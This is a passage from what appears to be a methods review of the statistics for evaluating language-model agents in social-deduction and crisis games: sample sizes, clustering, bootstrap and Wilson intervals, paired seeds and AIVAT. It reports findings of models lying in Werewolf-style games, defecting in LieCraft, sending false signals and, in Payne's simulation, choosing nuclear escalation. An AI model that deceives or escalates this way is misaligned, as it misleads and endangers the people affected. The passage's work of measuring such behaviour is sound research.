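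Other researchers are developing more efficient ways to sample rare events. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) monitor partly written answers and shift their sampling towards those that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes training a copy of the model to misbehave more often. Researchers can then sample from the copy and weight each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to write it, a technique called importance sampling. Both methods use the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply them to most hosted models.

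Searching for prompts that cause a failure takes fewer episodes, but it shows only that the model can fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. That probability depends on the prompts it averages over. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates for 12 models varied substantially with the prompt distribution.

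### Measuring a rate and comparing two models

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* either side, a study needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

episodes. For a rate near 50%, a margin of 10 points takes 96 episodes, 5 points takes 384, and 2 points takes 2,401. Rates further from 50% need fewer episodes for the same margin, but they usually call for a smaller margin. A margin of 5 points is useless for a rate of 1%. A margin of half a point, which is still half the rate itself, takes about 1,520 episodes.

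Comparing two models takes more, because both rates are uncertain. For a result to be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push half of all studies below the threshold. For 80% of studies to clear it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for the number of episodes per model gives

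*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*_1(1 − *p*_1) + *p*_2(1 − *p*_2) ] / ( *p*_1 − *p*_2 )².

Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 30% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 episodes per model. Distinguishing 20% from 40% takes about 80, and 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

### Clusters, partners and many comparisons

Clustering multiplies these numbers by the design effect. In the earlier example, 20 games per scenario gave a design effect of 2.9, so the 290 games per model become about 840, spread over 42 scenarios. Fewer games are needed if both models play the same scenarios, because part of the variation between scenarios cancels out.

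Partner variance also sets a minimum number of partners. A margin of 10 points requires a standard error of 5.1 points, or a variance of 0.0026. If the variance from partners and pairings is 0.01, the study needs at least four partners, even with unlimited games against each. With ten games per partner and a rate near 50%, it needs about 13 partners and 130 games, compared with 96 games if partners made no difference. If the variance from partners and pairings is 0.03, roughly the value in *When Agents Lie*, the minimum with unlimited games rises from four partners to 12.

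Making many comparisons increases the risk of false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, one comparison in 20 will look significant when there is no real difference. A study of 12 models has 66 pairs, so it would produce about three false differences on average if all the models were the same. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each comparison then has to meet a stricter threshold, which takes more episodes:

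| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Episodes per model to tell 20% from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 290 |
| 3 (all pairs of 3 models) | 1.7% | 390 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 490 |
| 66 (all pairs of 12 models) | 0.08% | 660 |

The number of episodes needed to correct for multiple comparisons grows slowly as comparisons are added, so a study that already has hundreds of episodes per model has enough to make the correction. The correction should count every comparison the researchers looked at, and that number can grow quickly. *LieCraft* has 12 models in ten themes, which allows 660 comparisons between models within themes. At a 5% significance threshold, about 33 of them would look significant by chance alone.

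In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) measured ten quantities in games where three traitors hide among ten agents. Each of three models played ten games in self-play. The largest difference between models was in traitor survival. On average, 93% of traitors survived to the end in the GPT-4o games, compared with 33% in the DeepSeek-V3 games. Based on the paper's standard deviations, this gap is nearly five standard errors, and a *t* test gives a *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models did not differ) of about 0.0005. This is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 comparisons (ten measures for each of three pairs of models). Curvo writes that the sample is too small for definitive significance tests, but that is too cautious for this difference.

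Ten games per model can therefore be enough when the difference is as large as 60 points. More games with the same setup would not show what caused the difference. Curvo suggests that GPT-4o is both better at deceiving and easier to deceive. Since GPT-4o played both sides, either trait alone could explain the result. Testing GPT-4o traitors among DeepSeek players, and DeepSeek traitors among GPT-4o players, would separate the two effects.

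### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players declared an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Territory shifted towards the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

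Some of the findings need only one game. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game, which shows that it can do so in this simulation. Claude once signalled nuclear posturing, a low step on the escalation ladder, and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

Even these findings depend on correct labels. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because the simulation replaced its action with a more extreme one, as it sometimes does to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Payne explains this in the main text, but three footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

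It is less clear whether the false signals deceived anyone. Payne's appendix describes signals in one passage as a way to communicate within a turn, but in another as visible to opponents only on the next turn. If the second description is correct, a false signal could not mislead an opponent about the action it announced, though it could still affect trust later.

The study also reports that no model used any of the eight options for making concessions in about 650 actions. Counted by game, zero in 21 gives an upper bound of 13% on the share of games in which either side concedes something. Payne also credits Claude with a "bright red line" against all-out war. The percentages in the paper imply 14 observations per model, from 12 games against the other models and both sides of one game against itself. Claude chose all-out war in none of its 14 observations, and Gemini chose it in one. Claude's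 upper bound is 19%, so these counts do not show that Claude is more restrained than Gemini.

The rankings have even less support:

| Model | Wins–losses | Win rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–4 | 67% | 39% to 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6–6 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4–8 | 33% | 14% to 61% |

The intervals overlap widely, although Payne calls the result "a clear performance hierarchy". Claude and Gemini each won three of their six games against GPT-5.2, so their records differ only because Claude won five of the six games they played against each other. Two evenly matched players would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. If all three models were equally good, the top model would still win eight or more games in 56% of tournaments like this one. If Claude's true win rate against Gemini were two in three, a test would need about 70 games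 between them for an 80% chance of detecting Claude's advantage.

In the most striking result, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10. This is the smallest value that three games in each condition can produce, so no result from these six games could have been significant at the 5% level. A complete reversal with four games in each condition would have given 0.03. Against both opponents together, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, which gives a *p*-value of 0.06.

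GPT-5.2's behaviour provides stronger evidence than its wins. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in one of six observations without a deadline and in all eight with one. The *p*-value is about 0.003, and it stays below 0.01 if the two sides of GPT-5.2's game against itself count as one observation. GPT-5.2 almost certainly escalated more in the games with deadlines.

It is less certain that the deadlines were the reason. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that each deadline was part of a scenario, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. The games without deadlines used scenarios such as a power struggle between a rising and a declining state, while those with deadlines used different ones, such as a regime fighting for survival. Payne also labels the two sets of games "v11" and "v12", which suggests they came from different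 versions of the simulation. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would resolve this, whereas playing more games of the same design would not.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give robust statistical confidence in every finding. Payne also notes that the scenarios cover only a few possible crises and that newer models will soon replace the ones tested. The paper calls for larger tournaments.

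### Sample sizes in published studies

Most claims depend on the number of games in each condition, so a study's total can be misleading. The table below lists the number per condition for ten studies, in order of size. The margin of error is for a rate near 50%, and the last column gives the 95% upper bound on a rate when no events were observed. Both columns assume that episodes are independent, so they show the best case. The margin is only a rough guide for the smallest samples.

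| Study | Condition | Episodes per condition | Margin of error (points) | Upper bound after zero events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | One model | 2–30 | ±18 at best | 78% to 10% |
| Payne | Pair of models | 6 | ±40 | 39% |
| Curvo | One model in self-play | 10 | ±31 | 26% |
| *Triadic Werewolf* | Model and learning stage | 10 | ±31 | 26% |
| *When Agents Lie* | Game and mix of models | 20 | ±22 | 14% |
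| Pham, *Peer Evaluation* | One model | 20–40 | ±22 to ±15 | 14% to 7% |
| Olson and colleagues | One model in one theme | 30 or more | ±18 | 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | Agent configuration | 80–200 | ±11 to ±7 | 4% to 1.5% |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Game configuration | 100 | ±10 | 3% |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Set of rules | 500 | ±4 | 0.6% |

*LieCraft* has enough games to show that some models defect more often than others, but thirty games are too few to measure how often a model defects in a single theme. Across all ten themes, each model played at least 300 games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected in 5% of missions while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in 80%, a gap far too large to be chance.

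Only the study by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues has enough games per condition to distinguish a 20% rate from a 30% rate with 80% power, and it compared two sets of rules, not two models.

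## Bootstrapping results from games

Some results, such as a model's Elo rating or the median number of lies in a game, have no simple formula for their standard error. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval for them with the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. A program draws new data sets at random from the games already played, recalculates the result for each one, and measures how much the results vary. This variation estimates how much the result would change if someone repeated the study.

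### The method step by step

In an invented study, a focal agent plays eight games, two against each of four partners, and makes ten statements in each game. The table shows how many statements in each game are deceptive.

| Partner | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 6 |

In total, 32 of the 80 statements are deceptive, a rate of 40%. To bootstrap this rate by redrawing games, a program follows these steps:

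1. Pick one of the eight games at random, copy all ten of its statements into a new data set, and return the game to the pool.
2. Repeat until the new data set, called a resample, contains eight games.
3. Calculate the deception rate in the resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are 10,000 resamples.
5. Sort the 10,000 rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining rates span the 95% interval.

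Because each game goes back into the pool, a resample usually repeats some games and omits others. One resample might contain A's first game twice, B's second game, both of C's games, and D's first game three times. It would have 38 deceptive statements out of 80, or 47.5%. Over many resamples, the rates have a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, which is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error. The interval runs from 26% to 55%.

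The formula for the clustered standard error also gives 7.5 points, without random draws. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity of interest is complicated. That seems right for a plain deception rate, but the bootstrap still has many uses in tournaments and other complex designs.

### Choosing what to redraw

The program could also redraw single statements or whole partners. The same eight games then give different answers:

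| What the program redraws | Contents of one resample | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 80 single statements | 5.5 | 29% to 51% |
| Games | 8 games with all their statements | 7.5 | 26% to 55% |
| Partners | 4 partners with both their games | 9.4 | 25% to 60% |
| Partners, then games | 4 partners, then 2 games drawn from each partner's 2 | 10.0 | 23% to 60% |

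Resampling individual statements ignores the correlation between statements from the same game, so the interval is too narrow for claims about new games. Resampling whole games preserves this correlation and works well if the games are independent, for example because each had a different partner. In this study, however, games against the same partner resemble each other, so a claim about new partners requires resampling partners.

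If the claim covers only these four partners, the program should redraw each partner's games separately, so that every resample has two games per partner. This gives a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too low because the bootstrap underestimates the error with only two games per partner. The standard formula for this design gives 5.0 points.

The bootstrap underestimates the variance here because resamples vary around the sample's average, and the sample is always closer to its own average than to the true one. With *k* independent units, the bootstrap variance is (*k* − 1)/*k* of what it should be, so it is too small by half with two units, a quarter with four, and about 3% with 30. In the invented study, correcting for this raises the standard error for new partners from 9.4 to 10.8 points. With only four partners, the interval also needs the *t* distribution's wider multiplier, 3.18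 instead of 1.96. It then runs from about 6% to 74%, almost twice as wide as the bootstrap interval.

*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) compared six ways of resampling data that come in blocks, such as games grouped by partner. Ignoring the blocks or resampling only within them gave a variance for the overall average that was misleadingly small, even in large samples. Resampling whole blocks came closest, with a variance too small only by a factor of (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of blocks.

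Redrawing blocks and then observations within them counts the noise within blocks twice. With four partners as the blocks, the double counting partly makes up for the quarter of the variance that redrawing only blocks misses. With 100 partners, ten games against each, and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between games with the same partner, it would make the interval about 19% too wide. Redrawing the largest independent unit and keeping everything inside it unchanged is usually better.

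### When focal agents are crossed with partners

Some studies make a claim about language models in general, both as focal agents and as partners. They may have every focal agent play every partner, which statisticians call a crossed design. Each result then shares its focal agent with some results and its partner with others, so there is no independent unit to resample. The same problem arises if one focal agent plays every partner in every scenario.

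Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method that redraws rows and columns separately:

1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each focal agent and a column for each partner.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, returning each row to the pool after drawing it.
3. Draw the same number of columns as the table has, in the same way.
4. Build a new table from the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. If the program drew a row twice and a column three times, their shared cell appears six times.
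5. Calculate the average of the new table, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.

The method also works when some pairs never played each other, because their cells stay empty. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes its use in experiments where people respond to a shared set of items.

To see how well it works, take *R* focal agents and *C* partners with one result per pair. Let σ_a² be the variance between focal agents, σ_b² the variance between partners, and σ_e² everything else, including effects peculiar to one pair. Owen (2011), in *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, gives these approximate variances for the overall average:

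- True variance: σ_a²/*R* + σ_b²/*C* + σ_e²/(*RC*)
- Redrawing single results: (σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_e²)/(*RC*)
- Redrawing rows and columns: σ_a²/*R* + σ_b²/*C* + 3σ_e²/(*RC*)

Resampling individual results divides every part of the variance by the total number of results, as if each game had a new focal agent and a new partner. In Owen's analysis of over 100 million Netflix film ratings, this mistake would understate the part due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

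Redrawing both rows and columns correctly estimates the variance from focal agents and partners but counts the remaining noise three times. Each row's average contains some noise from its cells, so redrawing rows counts that noise once. Redrawing columns counts it again, and combining the two counts it a third time.

Whether this matters depends on how noisy each cell is. Suppose ten focal agents each play ten partners, with a variance of 0.03 between focal agents, 0.01 between partners, 0.004 for pairings and 0.21 for the noise in a single game. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

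| Games per pair | True | Redrawing single games | Redrawing rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 6.9 |

With one game per pair, resampling rows and columns makes the interval about 30% too wide. With ten games per pair, resampling rows and columns makes it about 6% too wide, while resampling individual games makes it four times too narrow. These approximations assume many rows and columns. With only four focal agents, the bootstrap again understates the variance between them by a quarter.

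### Why no simple scheme is exact

McCullagh proved that no scheme of this kind can be exact for crossed data. The correct variance can be estimated without a bootstrap, using three quantities. MS_r is *C* times the variance of the row averages, MS_c is *R* times the variance of the column averages, and MS_e is the variance left over after removing row and column effects. The estimate is

(MS_r + MS_c − MS_e) / (*RC*).

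The subtraction is necessary because the noise in the cells appears in both the row averages and the column averages. In an unlucky sample, MS_e can be larger than the other two combined, which makes the estimate negative. A bootstrap variance can never be negative because it is an average of squared differences. McCullagh showed that any estimate based on squares and products of the results must allow negative values to converge to the true variance as the table grows. A bootstrap whose resampling does not depend on the results therefore cannot converge to the true variance.

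In *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, Menzel proposes a bootstrap that adapts to the data and converges to the right answer for any fixed distribution, but also proves that no procedure can be equally reliable across all distributions.

Owen suggests accepting an interval that is slightly too wide, which is reasonable when each pair has played many games. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the method to three or more crossed factors, such as focal agents, partners and scenarios, by redrawing each factor independently. The resulting intervals are also usually only slightly too wide.

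### Rare events and very few runs

The bootstrap only resamples the observed data. If an agent never deceives in 30 games, every resample contains 30 honest games, so the bootstrap interval for its deception rate is 0% to 0%, however many resamples are drawn. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 9.5%.

With three runs, there are only ten distinct resamples. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the chance is the same for the highest. Since 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval always runs from the lowest result to the highest. If results are equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, and the interval misses the true average. The 95% interval therefore contains the true average in only 75% of studies.

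An interval method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 yes-or-no questions and a known true rate. Both the bootstrap and the usual formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gave intervals that contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

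In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran similar simulations and also drew small samples from real benchmark results. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals by sample size.

| Data and method | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, simulated: bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Yes-or-no, simulated: Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
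| Yes-or-no, real: bootstrap | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Yes-or-no, real: Wilson | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Scores from 0 to 1, simulated: bootstrap | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| Scores from 0 to 1, simulated: logit-*t* | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

The bootstrap did worse on the simulated yes-or-no data because seven of the 12 true rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. With a true rate of 2%, a sample of 15 contains no events 74% of the time, and the interval is then 0% to 0%. Honest models in deception tests may well have rates this low, so studies of them could have the same problem. The problem is much smaller for rates nearer 50%.

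The last two rows apply to results such as the share of deceptive statements in each game. The logit-*t* interval stays between 0 and 1 because it stretches the scale near those limits before using the *t* distribution.

Bootstrap intervals for the difference between two models on the same yes-or-no questions were also unreliable, with coverage of 62.9% for 15 simulated questions and 88.6% for 100. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples smaller than 100. Sample size here means the number of independent units, such as games.

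Neither study simulated games, but a yes-or-no result from independent games has the same mathematics as one from independent questions.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The usual formula fails near 0% and 100% because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. An observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval instead asks which true rates are compatible with the observation. It includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from *p*. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* games, and with *z* = 1.96, its ends are

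[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. It excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

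A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each deception rate was before the study, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, *s* deceptions in *n* games give a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 0 deceptions in 30 games | 3 deceptions in 10 games |
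|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 60% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 11% to 60% |
| Exact | 0% to 11.6% | 7% to 65% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 11.2% | 11% to 61% |

The bootstrap interval for three deceptions in ten games includes 0%, even though a model that never deceives could not have produced that result. The exact upper limit for 30 honest games is 11.6% here, rather than the one-sided limit of 9.5%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error at each end.

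Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. All three alternatives to the bootstrap in the table assume independent games with yes-or-no results, so they do not suit results measured as a share of statements.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model can handle clustered data by giving each cluster its own rate and estimating how much those rates differ. Bowyer and colleagues tested one on questions that come in groups. In a deception test, the groups could be partners. The agent's rate with partner *t*, written θ_t, comes from a distribution around the overall rate θ:

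θ_t ~ Beta( *d*θ, *d*(1 − θ) ).

The larger *d* is, the less the rates vary between partners. The intraclass correlation between games with the same partner is 1/(1 + *d*), so *d* = 9 gives a correlation of 0.1.

A program draws many pairs of θ and *d* from their priors and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of deceptions with each partner. It then redraws the pairs in proportion to their weights, and the middle 95% of the redrawn θ values form the interval. Unlike a standard error based on a single estimate of the correlation, this interval also includes the uncertainty about *d*.

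In the simulations with clustered questions, only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size. Even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. But the comparison favoured the hierarchical model, because the simulated data came from the same model and priors used in the analysis. Under those conditions, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. When the researchers tried data that did not match the priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual formula.

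Their prior for *d* would also be a poor choice for many deception tests. It gives only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that *d* exceeds 9, so it nearly rules out correlations below 0.1. Data from many partners can override this assumption, but with only three or four partners, the interval will depend heavily on the prior and could be much too wide if the partners have little effect. Researchers should report the prior and show how the interval changes with another reasonable one.

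Larger statistical models can include separate terms for focal agents, partners, pairings and scenarios, and estimate all their variances together. This avoids the triple counting that affects the bootstrap in crossed designs. But it requires assuming a shape for each distribution, and Owen notes that such models are hard to fit when some pairs have played far more often than others. For a large, uneven tournament, redrawing rows and columns may be more practical.

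### Finding the number of runs from a large pool

Researchers can also use redrawing to plan a study. If they already have many episodes of one configuration, they can draw small samples to see how much the results would have varied with less data.

In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) bootstrapped results from a single agent that controls robot arms in a simulator. The agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and attempted 54 task variants 50 times each, for 2,700 episodes. Over the full pool, it scored 34.59 out of 100, including credit for partial success. The researchers then drew *n* attempts per variant and recalculated the score, repeating this 10,000 times for every *n* from 1 to 50.

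With six attempts per variant, the middle 95% of scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51. The team's first six recorded attempts gave a score of 36.55, about 2 points above the score for the full pool. Researchers with only those six attempts could not have known whether their score was too high or too low.

The range shrinks as *n* grows, so researchers can look for the smallest *n* that is precise enough. But the team drew attempts without returning them to the pool. With 50 attempts, every sample is the whole pool and the range has zero width, although 50 new attempts would give a slightly different score. The usual correction widens the range for six attempts from about 3.9 points either side to 4.2. For a margin of 2 points, the uncorrected ranges give about 18 attempts per variant, but new attempts would require about 27, or 1,458 episodes. Returning each attempt to the pool before the next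 draw largely avoids this problem.

In the paper's main comparison, the Qwen agent scored 31.39 without depth information from the simulator, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a published score of 28.97 with different agent software. Qwen's score came from six episodes for each of 42 tasks. If it varies about as much as the score in the pool, chance could easily explain the 2.4-point gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.90 with the same software as Qwen, and chance cannot plausibly explain that 20-point gap.

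The same method works for games. Villagers won 73.4% of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' 500 Werewolf games under the standard rules. In samples of ten redrawn from those games, the middle 95% of villager win rates would run from 40% to 100%. For a yes-or-no result like this, the binomial formula gives the range without a large pool of games. A pool is more useful for complex results, such as ratings or scores averaged over many scenarios. However, it can only show how results vary under the conditions already tested. Unless the pool includes many partners or scenarios, it cannot show how many new ones a broader claim would need.

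## Ways to learn more from each game

Researchers who cannot run more games can often get a more precise answer from the ones they play. Part of the spread in results comes from causes unrelated to the question, such as a lucky deal or a favourable seat. Researchers can keep these causes equal between conditions, or estimate their effect and subtract it. How much this helps depends on how much of the luck they can identify, which is most of it in poker but perhaps very little in games of conversation.

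### Using the same seeds in both conditions

A paired design plays every seed once in each condition and compares the results seed by seed. If a deal favours the werewolves, it favours them in both conditions, so its effect cancels. With *n* seeds, the variance of the difference between the two conditions is

(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2*r*σ_1σ_2) / *n*,

where σ_1² and σ_2² are the variances of a single result in each condition and *r* is the correlation between the two results on the same seed. If the variances are equal, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of games by 1/(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 doubles the value of each game, and a correlation of zero adds nothing.

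Gao and colleagues used 200 shared seeds for their main comparison, in which the good side won 20.5% of games without the running estimate of who the werewolves were (the belief summary) and 39.0% with it. The seeds divide as follows:

| | Won with summary | Lost with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Won without summary | 20 | 21 |
| Lost without summary | 58 | 101 |

McNemar's test looks only at the 79 seeds where the result changed. If the summary made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

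(|58 − 21| − 1)² / (58 + 21) ≈ 16.4,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 20,000 studies.

Pairing games by seed reduced the standard error of the 18.5-point difference only slightly, from about 4.5 points to about 4.2, because the correlation between games on the same seed was only about 0.1. Adding about 22 games per condition without pairing would have had the same effect.

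The seed fixed the roles but not the dialogue, and the summary changed the prompts, so the conversations soon diverged. Every game also had the same nine roles and used the same model for all nine players, so a new seed mainly changed which player had which role.

Pairing helps more when the seed fixes something important, such as the cards in poker or a scenario that makes lying tempting. It takes no extra compute and loses precision only if the correlation between the two games' results is negative. The analysis must treat each pair as one unit, because the two games are not independent.

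### The eight arms of the Werewolf audit

The full audit had 1,080 games in eight arms, or experimental conditions. All used the model deepseek-chat at temperature 0.6, and every game finished.

| Arm | Games | Good side won | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief summary | 200 | 20.5% | ±5.6 |
| Summary for everyone | 200 | 39.0% | ±6.8 |
| Summary for the good side only | 150 | 25.3% | ±7.0 |
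| Summary for the werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | ±7.4 |
| Summary from a simpler updating rule | 120 | 33.3% | ±8.4 |
| Milder prompt to follow the summary | 80 | 41.2% | ±10.8 |
| Stronger prompt to follow the summary | 80 | 36.2% | ±10.5 |
| Summary for everyone, high server load | 100 | 30.0% | ±9.0 |

Giving the summary only to the werewolves raised the good side's win rate by 10.8 points, while giving it only to the good side raised it by 4.8 points. One would expect the opposite if the summary simply helped whoever read it, so Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved.

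The evidence for this reversal is weak. The two restricted arms differ by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so either could be better. The werewolves-only gain is significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.02), but would not remain so after correcting for all possible comparisons among the eight arms. The main result is much stronger, but it does not show that the content of the summary was responsible. The agents without a summary still used a prompt written for agents that had one, which may have hurt their performance. The researchers propose testing a prompt designed for use without a summary, and a summary with its contents shuffled.

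The high-load arm repeated the condition in which the good side won 39.0% of games, but with 32 games running at once instead of four. The good side won 30.0%, almost exactly halfway between the main results with and without the summary. The 95% interval for the 9-point drop runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 2, so samples of 100 and 200 games are too small to distinguish it from noise. Neither arm had any failed replies, so they cannot explain the drop, but server load could have had some other effect.

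### Scoring decisions as well as wins

A game produces one winner but dozens of decisions. Scoring the decisions can reveal a change that the final result doesn't show, or show where a change in the win rate might have come from.

In the same audit, the witch tried to poison someone in 29 of 200 games without the summary and hit a member of her own side 22 times. With the summary, she tried in 11 games and made this mistake four times, but she still poisoned seven werewolves, the same number as without it.

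Gao and colleagues compare the share of poisonings that were wrong, which was 76% without the summary and 36% with it (*p* = 0.03). Counting wrong poisonings per game instead, 22 in 200 games against 4 in 200, gives a *p*-value below 0.001, because this measure also reflects that the witch poisoned less often with the summary. However, the good side won 37 more games with the summary and avoided only 18 wrong poisonings, so even if every avoided mistake had turned a loss into a win, this would explain only about half the gain.

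Decision scores work best when you can tell from the log whether a choice was right and when the players faced similar problems. In the audit, the summary's top suspect was a real werewolf in 68.6% of the decisions it covered, but this average includes decisions by werewolves, who already know their teammates. When only the good side had the summary, the figure was 49.3%, compared with roughly 37.5% for a random guess. Decisions from the same game also form a cluster. A better decision score is useful only if it measures what the study is about.

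### Rotating roles and repeating deals

Roles and seats can strongly affect results, as speaking order did in the Weakest Link game. If one model happens to speak first more often than another, a comparison between them will be misleading.

Rotation gives each model every role or seat equally often. Suppose an agent deceives in 90% of its games as a werewolf and 10% of its other games, and is a werewolf a third of the time. If roles are assigned at random, the variance of one result is 0.232. If the agent is a werewolf in exactly a third of its games, only the variance within roles remains, which is 0.09. Rotation then gives the same precision as 2.6 times as many games with random roles, provided the analysis calculates the standard error within each role. For a claim about werewolves alone, the agent should play a werewolf in every game.

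When two models compete, they can play each seed twice, swapping sides for the second game. This cancels any advantage the rules give to werewolves or villagers. It assumes that agents remember nothing from the first game, since an agent that recognised the deal would know the hidden roles.

In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, programs played the same deck order again with the seats swapped, as *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes. Poker researchers call this duplicate play. A program's duplicate score is the number of chips it wins beyond what its opponent won with the same cards, averaged over both seats.

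People do remember hands, so matches against humans use two people in separate rooms. In an example from Ganzfried (2015), *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, one player holds two aces against the computer's two kings and wins $5,000. The partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone favours the humans, but the two results combined put the computer $5,000 ahead.

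A 2007 match between two professionals and the program Polaris shows the effect. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that Ali Eslami lost $2,275 and Phil Laak won $2,670 with the mirrored cards. Their combined gain was only $395, and the match showed no significant difference in skill.

With more than two players, a single swap removes less of the luck. Softmax's poker environment for language models plays each shuffled deck twice and moves every player halfway around the table between the two hands. With six players, each one holds two of the six sets of cards, so the luck cancels between players in opposite seats but not across the whole table.

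### How AIVAT corrects for luck

Duplicate play cancels the luck of the cards but not the luck in players' random choices, such as whether to bluff. AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), can correct for both. It is based on a standard statistical method called control variates.

A control variate is a quantity that moves with the result and has a known average. If *v* is the result of a game, *w* the control variate and ω its average, the corrected result is

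*v* − *c*(*w* − ω),

where *c* is a constant. The correction averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected result. With the best choice of *c*, it multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between *v* and *w*. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

AIVAT makes a correction at each random event whose probabilities the researchers know. It needs a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from a given position. In an invented hand, it works like this:

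1. Before the next card, the agent's expected winnings, averaged over all possible cards, are 1 chip. A good card raises them to 6. The correction for the card is 1 − 6 = −5.
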